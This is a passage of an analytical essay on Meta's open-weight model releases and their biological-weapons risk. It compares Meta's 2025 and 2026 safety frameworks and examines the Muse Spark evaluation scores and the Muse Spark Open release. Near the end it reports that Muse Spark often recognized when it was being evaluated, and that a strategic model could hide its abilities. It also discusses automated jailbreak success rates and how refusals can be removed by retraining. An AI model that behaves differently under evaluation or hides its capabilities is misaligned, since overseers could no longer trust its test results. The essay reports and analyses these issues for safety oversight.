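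It is also uncertain how far the result extends to larger models. The biggest Llama 3.1 has almost sixty times as many weights, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to guide someone through an experiment. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models, though their largest had only 1.8 billion weights. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and actively suppressed a subject during training. An attacker would need over 20 times as much text to bring their one-billion-weight model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they would after filtering alone. The study used ordinary medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material.

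A weak filter may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several biological datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. A strict filter that removes dangerous virology makes a model less useful to people developing vaccines. Even so, these experiments show that the second premise is not always true, because a developer can publish weights with a safeguard that is hard to remove if it plans for this before training begins.

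### Meta's reasons for openness

Meta has defended open release on four main grounds: outside scrutiny, wide access, competition and the balance of power. Zuckerberg gave the fullest account in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, the same day.

Zuckerberg had argued in his 2024 letter that open models would be safer because many people could examine them. In the essay he compared them to software, writing that "widely deployed open source systems have proven more secure" because more people find the flaws and users can easily upgrade. Outside scrutiny of models is valuable, and several of the studies above needed open weights. But a security fix protects the software users who install it, while an attacker seeking dangerous biological help from a model will keep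 the old version when Meta publishes a corrected one. Scrutiny after release can therefore improve Meta's later release decisions but can't undo the release. Meta could get much of the benefit by letting outside experts test a model before publishing it.

Supporters of wide access argue that the same abilities help scientists find cures. Zuckerberg warned that restricting what individuals can do leads to centralization. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company, and that researchers can repeat each other's work because nobody can retire the model. These are good reasons to publish most models, but weaker reasons to release hazardous virology knowledge, which few users need and which a company could offer separately to researchers whose identity it has checked.

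Meta's competition argument, which it had already made in its February 2025 announcement, is about American leadership. In the essay, Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and set the goal "for American open source models to be the best globally". If Meta reaches that goal, and its lead extends to biology, it can no longer make the marginal-risk reply that an attacker could get equal help elsewhere. Zuckerberg also wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" in AI. If two months matter that much commercially, holding back a dangerous model for a few months may also help the people preparing defences, even if a Chinese company later publishes an equal one.

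The essay's central idea is the balance of power. Zuckerberg wrote that the courts would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than today if everyone had one. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where widely available AI would help people secure their systems, and argued that defenders will have more computing power than attackers. Biology is the hardest case for this argument because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. More computing power speeds up development much more than the other steps. Gopal and colleagues gave the example of COVID-19, whose variants spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took over a year.

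Zuckerberg seems to have recognized the difference, because his proposals for biology rely less on giving everyone the same model. He said AI laboratories should keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and he asked governments to control the production and distribution of harmful materials and to approve new treatments faster. He expected it to be "easier to regulate and control physical components than the spread of knowledge". These measures would be useful whether or not Meta publishes weights, but proposing them doesn't put them in place, and Meta doesn't wait for them before publishing.

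He also called for "additional humility" about the danger, since people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. This is fair evidence that few people want to, but weaker evidence of how many would succeed with better help, because lack of skill may have stopped some of those who tried. Zuckerberg wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge. That works for harms that start small and recur, but not for the catastrophes in Meta's Framework, because the first example could itself be a catastrophe.

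## What did Meta do when its own tests found high biological risk?

In April 2026, after running its own tests, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, would materially help people make chemical or biological weapons if they could use it without safeguards. Meta kept the weights private and offered the model through its assistant, Meta AI. Six months later it published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open.

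### The rules Meta rewrote

Meta replaced its 2025 Framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, so it probably settled the new rules with a fair idea of how the model performed. In the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta kept the three ratings and the method of starting from catastrophic outcomes, but changed much else:

| Question | 2025 | 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a model high risk? | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario | It could "substantially contribute" to one | Probably tighter |
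| What makes it critical? | It would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or its continued development could substantially contribute to one | Tighter |
| What does Meta do at critical risk? | Stop development | Continue with safeguards | Looser |
| What does Meta do at high risk? | Withhold the model until the risk is moderate | Release it once safeguards make the risk moderate | Almost unchanged |
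| Which outcomes count as new? | Those beyond the reach of existing tools | Those beyond the reach of existing tools other than general-purpose AI | Tighter |
| Which attackers matter for open weights? | People who might enhance the model | The same, explicitly including people who retrain it | Tighter |
| What will Meta publish? | Unspecified information about its tests | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

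Meta calls a model "a material factor" in an outcome if the model contributes substantially to it. Several models can each be a material factor, so an equally capable rival is a weaker excuse than it was. The older phrase, "uniquely enable", now appears in only one of the two routes to a critical rating. Meta still sets no numerical threshold, so its executives decide how much help is material.

Meta leaves general-purpose AI out of the baseline, so a catastrophe stays on its list even if some chatbot already makes it possible. The improvement is incomplete because Meta still lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models.

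Replacing "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" changes little for high-risk models, because in 2025 Meta could already release one once safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate. The rule for critical risk is looser than before. Meta's default used to be to halt development, but development may now continue if the risk is "within acceptable levels", which Meta explains elsewhere in the document as moderate or lower.

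Meta's most useful rule for open weights is to rate a model before applying safeguards. Because users can strip out the refusals, this rating is a better guide to an open release than the rating after safeguards. Meta also promises that when it considers publishing weights, it will train the model further in the relevant subject to find the upper limit of its abilities, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It says it would judge the safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model themselves.

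In Meta's example of adequate safeguards for a model above moderate risk, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use a typical range of attacks, such as prompts designed to trick the model. Meta said it might raise these minimums for riskier models or forms of release, but gave no separate figure for open weights.

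The 2026 Framework also makes clear which models are covered, which was in doubt for Llama 4. A model now counts as frontier AI if its training uses at least 10²⁶ calculations, or if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario without safeguards. Meta must publish each preparedness report "in a timely manner" and update it promptly if a closed model becomes open.

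The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the ratings. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, has the final say on whether a model is safe to release, and he also leads the laboratory that builds the models.

### High risk before safeguards, moderate after

Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on 28 April, twenty days after the model's launch. The company rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. The high rating was a precaution. Meta had not shown that the model could help cause a catastrophe, but the model had done too well on the tests for Meta to rule it out.

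Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which followed in July, gives results for an updated model. The scores below are percentages, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for comparison:

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virology laboratories | 49.7 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding and fixing faults in laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
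| ABC Bench, fragment design | Designing DNA fragments | 96.8 | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| BioTIER | Refusing hazardous biology requests or answering them safely | 98.0 | 97.7 | 75.4 |

A score of 49.7 on the virology test is well above the average for virologists, who scored about 22% on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access, as the researchers who built the test reported in 2025. The result for DNA fragments is relevant because poor advice on choosing fragments held back many beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. But these tests all examine a model working by itself, so they don't show what a beginner could do with its answers.

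Meta also tested Muse Spark on what it called bottlenecks, the obstacles between an attacker and a working weapon. The model scored 50.0 for biological threats. An open model that Meta did not name scored 56.3, and two others scored 25.0 and 29.0. Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what attackers could already download, but it still rated the model high risk, which suggests that the new standard had some effect.

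The refusal score of 98.0% is well above the 80% minimum, but Meta measured it on the deployed system, which included Meta AI's protections as well as the model. The score therefore does not show how often the model alone would refuse. The other safeguards also depended on Meta running the model. Meta had ways to detect and deter people who persistently tried to misuse it, and it monitored users' behaviour over longer periods.

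Such monitoring matters even when a model refuses nearly everything. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 50 versions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Meta can notice and block that person on its own service.

In a separate test covering many kinds of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test wasn't specific to biology, so Muse Spark may have resisted biological requests better. But the results show that a determined user could often get past the model's general refusals without retraining it.

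Meta credited the refusals partly to filtering Muse Spark's pretraining text. Even after this filtering, the model matched its leading rivals in virology and received a high rating for biological risk.

The tests themselves were also in doubt, because Apollo Research, which checks models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognized evaluations more often than any model it had examined. A model that recognizes a test could hide what it can do. Meta investigated and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. During the evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Muse Spark almost never mentioned being in a test. The biological rating is therefore probably sound, although Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently strategic model could make misleading results look credible.

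### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Fortune (2026) observed that Muse Spark was more proprietary at launch than its rivals' paid models, because outsiders could not pay to build on it. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In its preparedness report, Meta justified only the release within Meta AI, where all the safeguards applied.

The high rating is a plausible reason for keeping the weights private, but there is little evidence that it was the decisive one. PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns* attributes the decision to fears of chemical and biological misuse, but it is a machine-written summary of a single source. Wang gave a broader explanation in October. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports him saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons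 of security and performance. A company trying to catch up with its competitors also has a commercial reason not to give them its best model.

The 2026 Framework allowed Meta to publish the weights if it could show that its safeguards would keep the risk at moderate even after someone retrained the model. That is difficult to show, and keeping the model closed meant that Meta did not have to.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that longer reasoning by several cooperating agents did not change the model's risk ratings. Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July, kept the high rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta applied this rating to CB 1, the spread of known weapons to less skilled people, and CB 2, the spread of high-impact weapons to skilled people, but not to CB 3, the development of novel biological weapons. Meta also could no longer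 rule out high risk in cybersecurity.

Scores on using biological design software rose the most among the biological tests Meta listed for both versions, from an average of 39.2 to 55.2. The score on a test of evading the checks meant to catch dangerous DNA orders rose from 54.1 to 63.2. Meta judged that none of this created a new kind of risk. It let outside developers use Muse Spark 1.1 over the internet, with new safeguards for that form of access, and again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.

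The July refusal score of 97.7% may be more relevant to open weights than April's. Meta listed it under the name its report used elsewhere for the model without outer protections. If that label is exact, the refusals trained into the weights provided nearly all the protection. That would be encouraging for ordinary use, but it would not show that the refusals survive retraining.

### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

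Meta resumed publishing weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer. According to NVIDIA, Muse Glimmer is distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that Meta trained it on the larger model's outputs. Distillation can pass on hazardous knowledge, but a much smaller model usually retains less of it. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk moderate or lower in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

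Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that Meta would also give developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta promised to open that model's weights within a few weeks. A month earlier, Meta had rated the previous version high risk before safeguards. This public promise would have made it harder for Meta's reviewers to refuse the release, unless they had already finished their work on the open version.

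The release took more than nine weeks. In the meantime Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It also launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. By the time Meta opened a version of Muse Spark, it no longer regarded that model as its best.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October. The model has 816 billion weights, twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, but uses only 42 billion at a time. Meta did not state in the text which version it had released, but its August promise and the name of the announcement's picture file both suggest it was 1.2.

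According to Meta's announcement, Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, so a well-funded attacker would not need a hosting company that might notice what they were doing. Meta also recommended software for retraining the model, which makes retraining one of its intended uses. A safety assessment that covered only the original weights would therefore leave out much of what people will run.

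Mixpeek, a software company, reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, gates access to the download. This may deter casual users or create a record of who asked for access, but it gives little protection once someone reposts the weights elsewhere, as happened with the first Llama.

### The safety case for the open version

Meta devoted three short paragraphs of the announcement to safety. It had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training after the main training phase because open weights carry their own risks. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It had also evaluated the model under what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to the model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

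The announcement includes no risk rating from before the safeguards. Without one, "met the thresholds" could describe very different situations.

Muse Spark Open may have been only a moderate risk even without safeguards, but that would be surprising, since Muse Spark 1.1 was rated high risk in July and Meta advertised the open version as the most capable American model of its kind. Meta would have to explain the difference. It might have removed more hazardous material from the training data, or found that the open version did worse on biological tests. It might also have changed its definition of high risk between the April framework and the one it cited in October.

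If the model was still high risk before safeguards, its safety depends almost entirely on protections inside the weights. Meta emphasized post-training, the kind of protection that attackers can most easily undo. Under the April rules, Meta would have to consider attackers who undo it before concluding that the remaining risk was moderate. Meta did not mention testing for this in the announcement.

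A high refusal score for the version Meta released would not fill that gap, as OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed. The most informative result for Muse Spark Open would be its score on the same biological tests after someone removed its refusals and trained it to do as well as possible.

Data filtering might provide stronger protection, but Meta did not mention it in the announcement. Muse Spark Open probably inherited whatever filtering Meta did for the rest of the family. That filtering had not kept Muse Spark or Muse Spark 1.1 out of the high category, so Meta would need to have filtered the open version's data more heavily to resolve the concern about biological risk.

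Meta's best argument may be that the release might have added little to what an attacker could get elsewhere, but Meta did not make this argument. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and an open model had already outscored Muse Spark on biological bottlenecks in April. That comparison is only suggestive, because it involved an earlier version of Muse Spark and a single set of scores. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 Framework, under which a model can be a material factor in a catastrophe even if other models could have contributed in the same way.

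The timing is a weakness whichever explanation is right. Meta took twenty days to publish its report on the original Muse Spark, but it could still have withdrawn that model if a reader had found a serious mistake. It could not withdraw downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open, which was available to download before the full report was.

Kitson discusses the release in terms of competition and European law rather than biological weapons. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. European regulators could therefore require Meta to provide evidence it had not volunteered. Wang said he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and that he welcomed this. If they do, many of the people who retrain the model will be working where neither Meta nor American regulators have much influence over how they use it.
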